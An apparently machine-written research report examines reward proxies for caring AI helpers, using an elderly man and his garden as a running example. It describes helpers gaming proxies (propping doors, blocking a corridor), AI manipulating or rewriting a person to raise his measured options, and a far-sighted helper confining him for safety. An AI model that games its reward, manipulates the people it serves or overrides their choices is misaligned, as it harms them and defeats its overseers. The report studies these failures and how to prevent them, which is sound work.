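# Control over the helped agent as a shared cause of failure in AI objectives for care

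## What would it mean to measure care in a machine?

Researchers have proposed several ways to make an artificial agent care about others. The proposals considered here all use a reward function, a rule that scores how well the agent is doing, and the agent learns to raise its score. The designer has to choose what the score measures. It might measure how many options another person has, or how close that person is to getting what he seems to want. Although the proposals look quite different, they all measure something about the other agent and reward the machine when that measurement moves in the right direction.

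The plan assumes some idea of what care is. Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, give a definition that a programmer could at least start from. They define stress as the gap between an agent's current state and the state that would be best for it. This is broad enough to cover both a bacterium short of sugar and a person who can't sleep for worry. (They think "stress" is a good translation of the Sanskrit *duḥkha*, which translators often render as "suffering".) They then define care as concern to relieve stress, and intelligence as the capacity to find ways of relieving it.

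An agent of this kind starts by working to close its own gap. On their account, it needs no new machinery to work on someone else's. The sensors that measured only its own state begin to measure the other's too, and the same loop works to close both gaps.

In Mahāyāna Buddhism, a bodhisattva is someone who vows to reach awakening for the sake of all sentient beings, wherever and whenever they live. Doctor and colleagues propose this vow as a design principle for AI. They argue that the range of things an agent can care about largely determines how intelligent it is, so an agent committed to relieving everyone's stress has no upper limit on its intelligence. They don't test this experimentally, and the link between care and intelligence depends a good deal on how they define the two words.

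Doctor and colleagues recognize that attention to others is not enough for care. Māra, the tempter of Buddhist scripture, is as concerned with other beings as any bodhisattva, but he wants to prevent their awakening. They distinguish the two by scale, arguing that Māra only wants things to stay as they are, which takes less measuring and modifying than endless transformation does. This seems a weak basis for the distinction, because an agent can measure other people's states closely and change them a great deal without doing them any good.

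Later in the same paper, Doctor and colleagues extend the idea to machine learning by likening stress to negative reward. One system signals its stress, and a second system learns to act in ways that reduce the signal. Stress then works as "a real-time indicator of care". Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, develop the idea as "boundless care", in which an AI system would give heavy weight to signs of distress in others and treat them as its own errors to correct. In their experiment, they prompted the language model GPT-4o to reflect on contemplative principles and found that it did better on a safety benchmark, but they did not train a model on other people's distress.

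In *Engineering Compassion*, Sullberg favours the definition but distrusts the measurement. He restates stress as prediction error, the difference between what a system expects or wants and what it encounters. He doubts that anyone can fully specify compassion, and he warns that a system trained to maximise a metric such as engagement will flatter users to keep their attention. His essay considers only this definition and does not compare reward functions that might implement it.

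### A man who wants to go out to his garden

In a hypothetical example, an elderly man lives at home with a robotic assistant that can open and lock doors, move furniture, fetch things, steady him on a step and talk to him. Most mornings he wants to go out to his garden. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, imagines a similar machine for elder care that would help a person stand up and get to the bathroom. Here, the assistant is the helper and the man is the helped agent.

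On most days, getting to the garden is good for an elderly man. On an icy morning it may not be, or only if he has an arm to hold. The effect on him next year matters too. *Computational Principles of Caregiving* (Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) treats a caring action as one that does most for the other person later, when that person has to act alone. Kleiman-Weiner adds that with elderly people the emphasis shifts from building capacity to preserving it. So a helper that carries the potted plants indoors every day to save the man the walk may be pleasing him while also harming him.

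No sensor can measure this sort of good, and Kleiman-Weiner writes that it "cannot be directly optimized". He focuses instead on things a caregiver can work on, such as reducing risk and leaving room for safe exploration. But training the assistant still requires a numerical score for its recent actions.

In reinforcement learning, the designer gives the agent a reward function rather than telling it what to do. In each situation, or state, the agent takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number set by that function. Its policy is its way of choosing an action in each state. The policy usually starts out random, and over many trials it shifts towards the actions that bring in the most reward over time. Because the agent learns from reward alone, if the man's good does not appear in the reward function, training will not steer the helper towards it, except by luck.

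So the engineer replaces the helped agent's actual good with something a computer can calculate. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) recommend thinking of reward functions in general as proxies for the true objective, because real tasks are too complex to write down in full. A care proxy is a quantity that serves as the helper's reward in place of the helped agent's actual good. The measured state consists of the features of the helped agent that go into the proxy, such as his options, actions and approval.

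Much can be lost in replacing care with something measurable. Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, defines kindness as the motivation to maximise another individual's reward. The machine can't observe the other's reward function, so Hewson has it assume, as a first approximation, that this function is the same as its own. He concedes that this will be "far from the truth".

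### Four stand-ins for the man's good

A helper doesn't need to know what the man wants if it tries to keep his options open. The usual measure of this is empowerment, which is roughly how much a person's own actions can determine where he ends up. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two agents locked in two rooms, where the one with a key has more empowerment even if it never leaves. The helper earns reward when the man has more empowerment, for instance because the garden door is unlocked and the path is clear. Defenders of this objective like it because the man should be better placed to get whatever he turns out to want. *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the same idea to a robot that seeks out states in which the people near it are most empowered. A simpler version,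 which Yang and colleagues credit to Franzmeyer and colleagues, counts the choices open to the other agent and ignores how his actions lead to them.

The opposite approach is to infer the man's goals. In inverse reinforcement learning, the helper watches what he does, works out the reward function he seems to be pursuing, and adopts it. It sees him shuffle to the back door each morning, concludes that he wants to reach the garden, and earns reward when he gets there. Christian finds an element of care in this, since the stronger party takes on the weaker one's goals instead of imposing its own, and he notes that children of eighteen months already help open a door for an adult whose hands are full. Christian also sees a difficulty, because an elderly man who can barely move gives the helper little behaviour to learn from. A related method asks people which of two outputs they prefer and trains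 the system on their approval.

Inequity aversion comes from economics, where it helps explain why people turn down a lopsided deal even when refusing costs them money. A helper with this motive loses reward in proportion to the gap between what it receives and what the other agent receives, so it has a reason to share when it is better off. The idea fits best where both agents collect the same sort of thing. A household robot's payoff is harder to define, since it could be battery charge or finished chores.

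The last proxy, influence, has the weakest claim to be about care. Jaques and colleagues proposed it in 2019, mainly to get groups of learning agents to coordinate. Each agent earns reward for the causal effect of its actions on what the others do, which it estimates by comparing their likely behaviour with how they would probably have behaved had it acted differently. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the reward is the same whether or not the influence benefits anyone. The helper would score as well by talking the man out of going to the garden as by getting him to go. Influence might still pass for a social motive because an agent can hardly affect others reliably without paying attention to them.

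These four proxies come from separate lines of work, and treating them as answers to one question is this report's interpretation. The closest published list is in *The cognitive science of caregiving*, a 2025 symposium paper by Gopnik, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues. Gopnik distinguishes carers who aim at what is objectively good for a person, carers who aim at what the person thinks is good, and carers who try to give the person the means to pursue their own goals. Goal inference fits the second aim and empowerment fits the third. Equalising payoffs comes closest to the first, though an equal outcome for the person and the helper can easily differ from what is good for the person. Influence fits none of the three. In the same paper, Kleiman-Weiner gives his own account of care, which is generally too hard to compute, and names empowerment maximisation as one possible approximation to it.

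### Paying for toilet trips

The economist Joshua Gans once offered his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother go to the toilet. According to Christian, Gans soon found that she was force-feeding the boy water so that he would go more often and she would earn more.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, which Karwowski and colleagues quote in its popular form, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Before the girl was paid, the number of assisted trips was probably a fair sign of how helpful she was being. Once she earned a dollar for each trip, she had a reason to find ways of raising the number that had nothing to do with helping, and she found one. In the pattern Karwowski and colleagues describe, working towards the proxy improves the true objective for a while, after which further effort makes it worse.

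They also checked how often this happens. In small simulated worlds, they drew pairs of reward functions at random, treated one of each pair as the true objective, and mixed in increasing amounts of the other to make a series of proxies. Then they optimised each proxy increasingly hard and tracked the true score. It rose and then dropped in 19.3 per cent of the experiments, so the effect is common but not typical. It is hard to say how far that figure applies to care, because nobody picks a care proxy at random, and a capable machine in a real house has many more ways to raise its proxy score than an agent on a small grid.

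Goodhart's law describes a pattern but doesn't explain why a given measure fails, and there are several types of Goodhart failure with different causes. If Gans had paid his daughter for each day her brother stayed dry, instead of for his toilet trips, she could have stopped him from drinking. The problem with both measures seems to be that Gans was paying one child for a fact about another, and she could change that fact herself in ways that did her brother no good.

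The four care proxies may have four separate faults or share one. Each may be a poor measure for its own reasons: options are not the same as wellbeing, people act against their own interests, equal shares can be equally bad, and influence was never meant to measure benefit. Engineers would then need four different repairs. But all four may go wrong as the dollar did, because each rewards the helper for some state of the man that the helper itself can bring about, and the easiest way to bring it about need not be good for him. Counting his options more precisely or guessing his goals more accurately would then leave the main problem in place, as long as the helper still gained by influencing him. Research on agent incentives can test formally for such a gain. Still, a helper that changed nothing about the man's situation would leave him standing at the back door.

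## What does the claim of a shared cause say?

On the shared-cause view, the problem is that the helper is rewarded for shaping the elderly man, where shaping means any change the helper causes in the measured state, whether or not it does him good. The view doesn't imply that changing him is wrong, since any useful helper will change something about his situation. Unlocking the garden door is shaping if the proxy counts open doors, and talking him out of going outside is shaping if the proxy depends on what he seems to want.

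Nobody seems to have published this argument for all four proxies together. Its parts come from research on agent incentives and on reward learning, and a reconstruction might run like this:

1. Each care proxy takes its value from a measured state of the helped agent, such as his options, his apparent goals, his payoff or his actions.
2. The helper's actions can change that measured state.
3. So the helper can earn reward by shaping the helped agent.
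4. Some ways of shaping him raise the proxy but do him no good, or do him harm.
5. Training moves the helper towards whatever raises the proxy most, whether or not it does him good.
6. In the failures that researchers have observed, the helper was raising its reward in one of these useless or harmful ways.
7. So the four proxies fail for the same reason.

The weak version of the view is statement 3, that each proxy makes it possible to gain reward by shaping the man. The strong version is statement 6, that the failures people have seen happened that way.

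A critic who accepts the weak version concedes very little, since the same is true of almost any reward for a useful result. The weak version could still be false of a particular proxy. If the helper learned the man's goals only from videos made before it arrived, nothing it did afterwards could change what it had inferred. Researchers call this kind of learning process uninfluenceable.

The strong version could easily be false even if the weak one is true. A helper that has seen too little of the man's behaviour may guess wrongly and wheel him to the kitchen when he wanted the garden. That is a failure of care, but the helper gained nothing by shaping him, so preventing it from gaining reward by shaping him wouldn't correct the mistake.

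### Following the arrows

Checking the weak version for a given proxy requires working out what the helper's actions affect and what its reward depends on. Causal influence diagrams show both. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, begin with an ordinary causal graph, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. For example, a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm affects whether the security company calls. If someone sets off the alarm by hand, the company may well call, but no burglar appears, because intervening on one item changes only what lies downstream of it.

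An influence diagram adds an agent to the graph. One item becomes the decision, which the agent controls, and another becomes the utility, which the agent tries to maximize on average. For a helper in training, the utility is its reward. Every other item is a chance variable. An arrow from an item to the decision means the agent knows that item's value when it decides.

In one of their examples, a machine learning system recommends how many calories a person should eat, and its utility is the person's fitness. The right number depends on how active she is, which the system can't observe, so it uses the step count from her fitness tracker. Arrows run from her activity to the step count and from the step count to the recommendation, but none runs from the recommendation back to the step count, so the system can't change the count. If its advice affected how far she walked and the designers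 rewarded it for the step count itself, the system could increase its reward by changing the count.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) still uses these diagrams to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

A diagram of this kind shows which things affect which, but not by how much. A full model also gives the size of each effect, and this difference matters a good deal for the shared-cause view.

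### When does an agent gain by controlling something?

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who cares about her students' test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. Her decision affects the results directly, perhaps because students can watch the lecture twice, and also through attendance. The effect through attendance is how much the expected results would change if she kept the lecture offline but attendance became what it would have been with the lecture online. If they would change, she has an incentive to control attendance.

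Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, call this an instrumental control incentive and define it for any variable X. Let U be the agent's utility, and let U′ be the utility it would get if it made the same decision but X took the value that some other decision would have given X. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, the expected values of U and U′ differ, given what the agent knows when it decides.

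Everitt and colleagues prove that the diagram alone shows where an instrumental control incentive is possible, whereas checking for one directly would require the full model, including its numbers. A diagram with one decision admits such an incentive on X if and only if a directed path, meaning a chain of arrows that all point the same way, runs from the decision through X to utility.

The first half of the proof shows that without such a path there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are. Either the decision can't affect X or X can't affect utility, so giving X a different value in the way described leaves utility unchanged. The second half shows only that a path makes the incentive possible. Carey and colleagues build a single model in which every variable along the path copies the one before it and all the others are set to zero. Utility then equals the decision, and X carries the whole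 effect, so the incentive exists. With other numbers, the incentive might be tiny or absent.

The lecturer has no control incentive over how many students fall ill, because she can't affect the number, although she would be glad of fewer absences. An earlier definition, from the 2019 paper, counted anything an agent would benefit from controlling. Carey and colleagues point out that, under that definition, a chess program would always have an incentive to control whether its opponent resigns immediately, even with no way to bring this about. The later definition is the right one for a helper, because it matters whether the helper can change the man's wants, as well as whether it would benefit if they were simpler.

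Everitt and colleagues apply the criterion to a recommender that chooses posts for a user and gets reward for his clicks. The posts can change his opinions, which affect what he clicks on, so the recommender may get more reward by changing his opinions.

### The diagram for a care proxy

A care proxy produces a diagram of the same shape. A single decision represents the helper's whole policy over months of living with the man. An arrow runs from that decision to the measured state, and another from the measured state to the reward. The man's own decisions are chance variables, as are the weather and the state of his knees. By the criterion, this diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the measured state. The weak version therefore holds for any proxy whose measured state the helper can affect.

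The diagram must also include the man's welfare. An arrow runs to it from the helper's decision, since the helper can do him good or harm. If the proxy is reasonable, another arrow runs from his welfare to the measured state, because a man who feels well moves around more and has more options. This creates a longer path from the decision to the reward, through his welfare and then the measured state, by which the helper can increase its reward by making him better off. No arrow runs directly from his welfare to the reward, since the proxy would then be unnecessary.

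A helper can also harm him without having any incentive to. Instrumental control incentives exclude side effects, as Everitt and colleagues note, even those that every optimal policy shares. In an example from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He knew this would happen but gained nothing from it. Most of the harm that worries critics of care proxies is probably like this. The helper gains nothing from the man's misery, but its reward gives it no reason to avoid causing it.

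The analysis depends on the diagram being correct. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this line of work descriptive, because it starts from a given causal graph and works out what the agent has an incentive to do. An engineer who forgot that the robot's conversation could change the man's mind would leave out an arrow and might conclude that there was nothing to worry about. Another limit, which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, is that their results don't help compare the strength of different incentives.

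### Ten units of effort

An example with invented numbers shows why strength matters. Suppose the helper has ten units of effort to spend in a morning, and its reward is a reading of how many places the man can get to. A unit spent clearing the garden path and steadying him on the step adds 2 to both his welfare and the reading. A unit spent propping open the doors of rooms he never uses adds 3 to the reading, but it lets in a draught and takes 1 from his welfare.

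If the helper spends h of its ten units on the path and the rest on the doors, the reading is 2h + 3(10 − h), or 30 − h. The man's welfare is 2h − (10 − h), or 3h − 10. Each unit the helper moves from the path to the doors raises the reading by 1 and lowers his welfare by 3. A helper that maximises the reading puts all ten units into the doors, for a reading of 30 and a welfare of −10. If it had put all ten into the path, the reading and his welfare would both have been 20.

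Now suppose the doors are stiff, so that a unit spent on them adds only 1.5 to the reading.

| Units on the path | Units on the doors | Reading if a door unit adds 3 | Reading if a door unit adds 1.5 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 17.5 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 15 | −10 |

With stiff doors the best reading is 20, and the helper gets it by clearing the path. The helper switches at 2, where a unit on the doors and a unit on the path are worth the same to it. The diagram is the same in both cases, with arrows from the helper's decision to the reading and from the reading to its reward. In both cases the helper has an instrumental control incentive on the reading, which is why it clears the path when the doors are stiff.

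The path is therefore necessary for this failure but not sufficient. Without it, neither the doors nor the garden would affect the reward, so the helper would have no reason to prefer the doors. When the path exists, the helper may do harm or good, depending on how much each kind of effort adds to the reading.

As with the toilet trips, the reading could look like an excellent measure until the helper thought of the doors. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that not every proxy becomes harmful when an agent optimises it, and that the outcome depends on the measure, the environment and the agent's options.

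### Students who cheat, and students who could

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) study a case similar to the invented example. A student has a fixed budget of effort, which he can spend on studying or on cheating on the test, and his teacher sees only the marks. If a unit of studying adds 2 to the test mark and a unit of cheating adds 3 (the same rates as for the garden path and the doors), he can replace each unit of studying with two thirds of a unit of cheating, get the same mark, and have effort left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that when such a swap exists, no grading rule that rewards higher marks will get him to study.

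Then they add homework, which the student can copy from the internet. Copying adds 3 to the homework mark and studying adds 2, so on each piece of work alone he does better by being dishonest. But studying raises both marks. To replace a unit of studying, he now needs two thirds of a unit of cheating and two thirds of a unit of copying, which is more effort than he saves. A teacher who balances the two marks properly can get him to spend all his effort studying. In the simplest case, where marks rise in proportion to effort and count equally, a unit of studying adds 4 to his total and a unit of cheating or copying adds 3.

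The same thing would work on the helper. Suppose its reward also included the man's daily step count. Each unit spent clearing the path also adds 2 to the step count, because he walks more, while each unit spent shaking his step counter adds 3. Ten units on the path now earn 40, and ten units on any mixture of the tricks earn 30. The helper therefore clears the path, even though each of the two measurements has a trick that would raise it more per unit.

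This is quite a serious problem for anyone who would reject a proxy just because there is a path from shaping to reward. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) reaches a similar result with a different argument. If the optimisation wastes no resources and the proxy includes the things people currently care about most, then raising the proxy also raises true utility, at least for changes close to the starting point.

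This may not fully apply to a robot in someone's house. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the teacher knows every way of raising the marks and how well each one works. The designer of a household robot doesn't know this, and a single easy trick that raised both readings would remove the benefit of having two.

Supporters of the shared-cause view and the proxy-specific view can agree about the path but disagree about the rates. On the proxy-specific view, the rates cause the failure, and each proxy has its own rates. An engineer would identify which useless actions score too well under a given proxy and correct the measurement until they no longer did.

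The shared-cause reply is that the rates change as the helper becomes more capable. A less capable helper may know only tricks worth 1.5, so it helps. A more capable one tries more things, and a single trick worth more than 2 is enough to turn it away from the garden path. Correcting the measurement for that trick leaves the helper with the same reason to look for another. This seems right, but it is a prediction about what capable helpers will find, and we can't settle it with arithmetic.

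### Three tests

Evidence about the actual proxies has to settle it instead. The following tests are this report's own, although they borrow from the work on incentives:

1. Does a directed path run from the helper's decision through the measured state to its reward?
2. Does the known failure of the proxy use that path?
3. Does the failure vanish when designers cut the path?

Reading how an algorithm computes its reward and when it takes its measurements is usually enough to tell whether the path exists. Finding the path establishes the weak version of the claim for that proxy. Its absence would be more interesting, because the shared-cause view would then fail in one of its four cases.

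It is harder to establish whether a failure uses the path, because helping and shaping for its own sake can earn the same reward. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender whose user likes either comedy or drama. He watches anything that matches his taste or is addictive. The recommender earns 1 if he watches and 0 if he doesn't, so it does equally well by showing him what he likes or by showing him addictive material. The diagram is the same for both policies, and by the same theorem it admits the same incentives.

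They define an agent as intending an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent. They prove that the graphical criterion for intention is the same as the one for instrumental control incentives. But their definition also identifies the agent's reason for acting, which the strong version needs. Suppose someone fixed the helper's reading at 30 regardless of what it did. The helper would no longer have a reason to prop open the doors, so it had been doing that for the reading. If someone instead guaranteed that the man would be cold, the helper would still prop them open, so his discomfort was a side effect.

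The same method can show that a reward was not the cause of a failure. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent that di Langosco and colleagues trained on the video game CoinRun, where the coin had always been at the far right of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. So it hadn't been acting to get the coin, even though the coin was the goal of the game. A helper might fail in the same way, by learning a habit that happened to go with high reward in training. Its failure would then be little evidence about whether the reward was a good one.

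The method can also mislead. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate some French text that contained instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Taken literally, the method implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him. Presumably the extra sentence just made it clear what the text was. Fixing one outcome in a real experiment tends to change other things, so a change in behaviour is good evidence only if little else has changed.

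A helper can also fail by leaving things out. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) models an agent that divides its effort among many aspects of a task, only some of which affect its score. The agent never puts more than the ideal amount of effort into the unscored aspects, and usually puts in less. The paper presents this as an instance of Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 result in economics that people move their effort away from whatever is hard to measure. Under a reward for getting the man outdoors, a helper might never sit and talk with him. This neglect could happen even if everything the helper did was good for him. A case supports the strong version of the claim only if the harm comes from what the helper did to the measured state.

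Cutting the path gives the most direct evidence. Everitt and colleagues propose replacing actual clicks in their recommender's reward with clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's preferences before the recommender influenced him. The posts may still change his opinions, but that change no longer increases the reward. The recommender still has an incentive to choose posts he would have liked, because those raise the predicted clicks. This works only if the model's predictions don't reflect the influence of earlier posts. One way to avoid that influence is to train the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

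A cut may remove fewer control incentives than it appears to. *MONA* (2025) uses the same criterion to compare two ways of training an agent that takes many actions in a row. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent has an incentive to control every state and reward from the present action onwards. The alternative method trains each action on its immediate reward and an approval reward, so the agent has an incentive to control the approval but not later states. If the approval comes from the person the agent is meant to help, one path through that person is still open.

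Carey and colleagues warn that an agent with no incentive to control one variable may behave as if it had one, because the same actions help it to control something closely related. For example, a designer might stop rewarding the helper for what the man says he wants, reward it for where he goes instead, and find that it talks him out of the garden just as often. The failure would then come from the helper's incentive to control where he goes, so it would not count against the shared-cause view, though it could look as if it did.

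A helper whose reward didn't respond to the man at all would leave the doors alone, but it would also leave the garden path under snow. Path-specific objectives are meant to avoid this by removing only some of an action's effects from the reward. For a fair comparison, the helper must still be able to earn reward by helping him.

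## Does a helper that maximises someone's options end up controlling that person?

A helper rewarded for the elderly man's options can earn that reward by unlocking the garden door. It may also earn it by keeping him out of places where he has few options, even if he wants to be in one of them. Whether it does so depends on how it counts his options and how far ahead it looks.

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment, the usual measure of an agent's options, in 2005. They wanted a goal that an animal or a robot could pursue for itself without knowing what it would need later. Their examples were a bacterium in a rich patch of sugar, a chimpanzee with high social status and a person with money, each better placed for whatever comes next. Other researchers then built agents that maximise someone else's empowerment.

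### Options in bits

The definition uses mutual information, which is how much learning one thing reduces your uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose the man is in state s, takes a sequence of n actions, a, and ends up in state s′. His empowerment is

E(s) = max I(a; s′)

where I is the mutual information and the maximum is over every way he could choose his actions.

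If each action has only one possible result, his empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states he can reach. A room where he can reach 8 cells gives 3 bits, and a dead end with 2 cells gives 1 bit. States he reaches by chance don't count. If a faulty wheelchair took him to a random cell whichever button he pressed, he could still end up in any of the eight, but his empowerment would be zero.

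Empowerment is a maximum over all the ways a person could behave, including ways he would never adopt. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) uses a variant called effective empowerment, which is the mutual information under the policy the person actually follows. Suppose a man can reach eight places but goes to the garden seven mornings in eight and to the kitchen on the other. His empowerment is 3 bits and his effective empowerment is about 0.54. Effective empowerment is easier to compute because it requires no search for a maximum, but it depends on his habits. A helper could raise it to 3 bits without giving him anywhere new to go, by leaving him so unsure of what he wants that he picks among the eight places at random.

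Suppose the room of eight cells opens onto a passage of two cells, and what he wants is at the end of the passage. The helper can stand in the opening or stay out of the way. With a short look-ahead, it counts only the cells he can reach in the next step or two, and with a long one it counts every cell he could eventually reach.

| How far ahead the helper counts | He enters the passage | The helper blocks the passage |
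|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| Long | 3.3 bits | 3 bits |

The helper's calculation does not include the person's goal. Blocking him raises the helper's score with the short look-ahead but lowers it by 0.3 bits with the long one, which counts all ten cells while the passage is open because he can always walk back out.

### A helper in the doorway

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning Without External Rewards*, trained a helper in a very similar situation. The helped agent, which they call the leader, had already learned to fetch a green apple in a small grid. The helper knew nothing about the apple. It earned reward for the leader's choice, which they measured in three ways:

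- Discrete choice is the number of states the leader can reach in n steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, which is high when the leader could be in many places with similar probability.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action, so it looks only one step ahead.

All three depend on the leader's own policy. If each move has only one possible result, entropic choice equals empowerment computed under that policy, so it is closely related to the effective version. These measures are more practical than Klyubin's because a helper can estimate them by watching the leader. To compute Klyubin's measure, the helper would need to know every action open to the leader and have a simulator to try them in.

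In the door scenario, a door separated the leader from the apple and stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. In the dead-end scenario, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a narrow corridor, so the leader needed no help, but the helper could get in its way.

Franzmeyer and colleagues varied two settings. The horizon, n, was 1, 3 or 12 steps, and 12 is effectively infinite in a grid this small. The discount factor, which sets how much the helper's later rewards count, was 0.1 or 0.7. A reward three steps away is worth about a third of an immediate one at 0.7, and a thousandth at 0.1.

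With longer horizons and the higher discount factor, the helper opened the door and kept out of the corridor. With short horizons and the lower discount factor, it did not help with the door. With short horizons and the higher discount factor, it went to the mouth of the corridor and stayed there, so the leader never got the apple. The blocking appeared when a helper that planned ahead counted the leader's options over only a short horizon. All ten simulations of each setting gave the same outcome. The behaviour was also the same for discrete and entropic choice, and when both agents were trained together from scratch.

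Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that a large enough horizon and discount factor prevent the failure. Their comparison with an earlier method, Assistance via Empowerment (Du and colleagues, 2020), makes this look less general. That method estimates a person's empowerment from random simulated behaviour. In the same grids, with horizons from 1 to 12, it opened the door only at horizons of 2 to 5 and stayed out of the corridor only at 1 and 2, so only a horizon of 2 worked in both scenarios. Looking further ahead made the blocking worse. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the method's estimate mixes the helper's own empowerment with the leader's. If so, this is a fault in one proxy, and the helper's actions would still affect the leader's options after it was corrected.

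### Where more options did mean more help

The results in larger environments were good. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple at the same time to collect it. A helper rewarded for the leader's immediate choice performed almost as well as one trained directly on the leader's reward, and far better than one acting at random.

The reason seems to be that choice and success were correlated in this game. With a cooperative partner, the leader collected 94.3 per cent of the possible reward, and its immediate choice averaged 55.3 per cent of the maximum. With a partner moving at random, the figures were 4.0 and 19.1 per cent. A leader stuck beside an apple waiting for help has only one sensible action, while a leader with a reliable partner can go for any of several apples.

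In a game of tag where three helpers protected a leader from pursuers, helpers trained to maximise the leader's choice did better than helpers trained on the leader's actual reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because the leader's reward changed only when a pursuer caught it, while its choice changed at every step and gave the helpers more to learn from. They also tried a non-spatial task, in which a helper handed out three kinds of resource to two consumers without knowing which kinds each one used. Random distribution left the consumers without what they wanted 34 per cent of the time. Every version of the choice reward cut this to about 8 per cent, much the same as training on the consumers' real preferences.

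These are early results from small simulations, and in the main experiments the leader's policy was frozen. The helper could change where the leader was able to go but not what it was trying to do, so the experiments could reveal blocking but not persuasion. They also provide little evidence about cases where more options don't serve a person's interests, because in foraging and tag options and interests rose together. Later researchers extended the basic idea to language models and to measures that count goals instead of states.

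### If everyone wants power anyway

Cannell (2022) goes much further in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, arguing that a safe AI only needs to empower us and doesn't need a detailed model of human values.

Cannell starts from instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, such as knowledge, wealth and staying alive. If nearly everyone needs power to get what they want, then an AI that gives people power serves nearly everyone. Cannell adds that a selfish AI would also need to estimate empowerment and to model itself and others. An altruistic AI could use the same machinery to estimate someone else's empowerment.

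This gives him an unusual reply to Goodhart's law. He claims that as an agent gives more weight to the distant future, the best plan for gaining power and the best plan for its real goals become almost the same. Empowerment would then be the one proxy that improves with harder and longer planning. The theoretical support for this is weaker than he suggests. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite a result by Turner and others that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions favour keeping options open, but they note that it guarantees nothing about any particular agent. The result also concerns an agent's own options, whereas a helper is rewarded for someone else's. A person who saves for years to buy a house by the sea will eventually spend the money, and a helper rewarded for that person's options then loses reward.

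In the replies, Charlie Steiner objects that an AI maximising his power would oppose his using it, and would gain most by persuading or rewriting him to want power as an end in itself. Another commenter compares two cases. In the first, the AI gathers resources on Monday and gives them to the person on Tuesday. In the second, it brainwashes the person on Monday to want power more, and from Tuesday he gathers more for himself. The commenter can't see how the formula would distinguish these cases in the way we would like.

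Cannell gives three answers. An AI more capable than a human will find it easier to create wealth for him than to turn him into someone who can create it. It must also preserve his identity, or it would be empowering somebody else. And if it seeks his empowerment, it will give him power over the AI itself. The first answer, like the earlier example of the stiff doors, depends on which option takes less effort, and influencing someone by talking takes little. Cannell writes that using clever words to steer people towards future empowerment "seems like fairly low hanging fruit". He also expects that human minds could eventually become the limit on human empowerment, and that the AI would then seek to change them, though he thinks such changes would probably be in our long-term interest.

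Other replies concern people who want something that would reduce their options. The commenter JenniferRM asks what the AI would do if, after centuries of good life, she decided to die. Cannell accepts that the AI would not want her to give up, but argues that a fully aligned AI would also prevent suicide, because a person's healthy earlier self would want it to. Another commenter replies that several countries allow euthanasia. Milder cases raise the same difficulty without depending on whether an AI should prevent suicide. A tourist who goes down in a submarine and a protester who has himself tied to a tree both deliberately give up options for a while.

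Cannell concedes that empowerment always favours the long term over short-term enjoyment, such as a good meal today. He would use learned human values to cover the short term, and says this is why his title includes "almost". That is quite a large concession, because the helper still has to infer what people want.

A helper that looks far ahead can also confine someone for safety. Suppose that on an ordinary winter day the elderly man can reach eight places, worth 3 bits. Unlocking the garden door one icy morning would raise this to sixteen places, or 4 bits, for that day, but it carries a 1 in 300 chance that he will fall and spend the rest of his life in bed with 0 bits. The expected loss is 0.01 bits for each later day, so a helper that adds up his bits over fewer than 100 days unlocks the door, and one that looks further ahead keeps it locked. The numbers are invented, but the direction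 of the effect doesn't depend on them. A longer horizon makes the helper move out of the corridor, and it also makes the helper more cautious about anything that might do lasting harm.

One objection in the replies is that an AI could place someone in front of a machine that encrypts whatever he does and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. His empowerment would be enormous because each action would lead to a different future, but he would have no idea which action led where. Cannell anticipates part of this in his essay, where he points out that some string of characters, typed into the internet today, would give you billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and that a naive measure counts that money as yours already. He thinks a good measure would count only what a person could realistically work out how to reach.

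### Counting the goals he can reach

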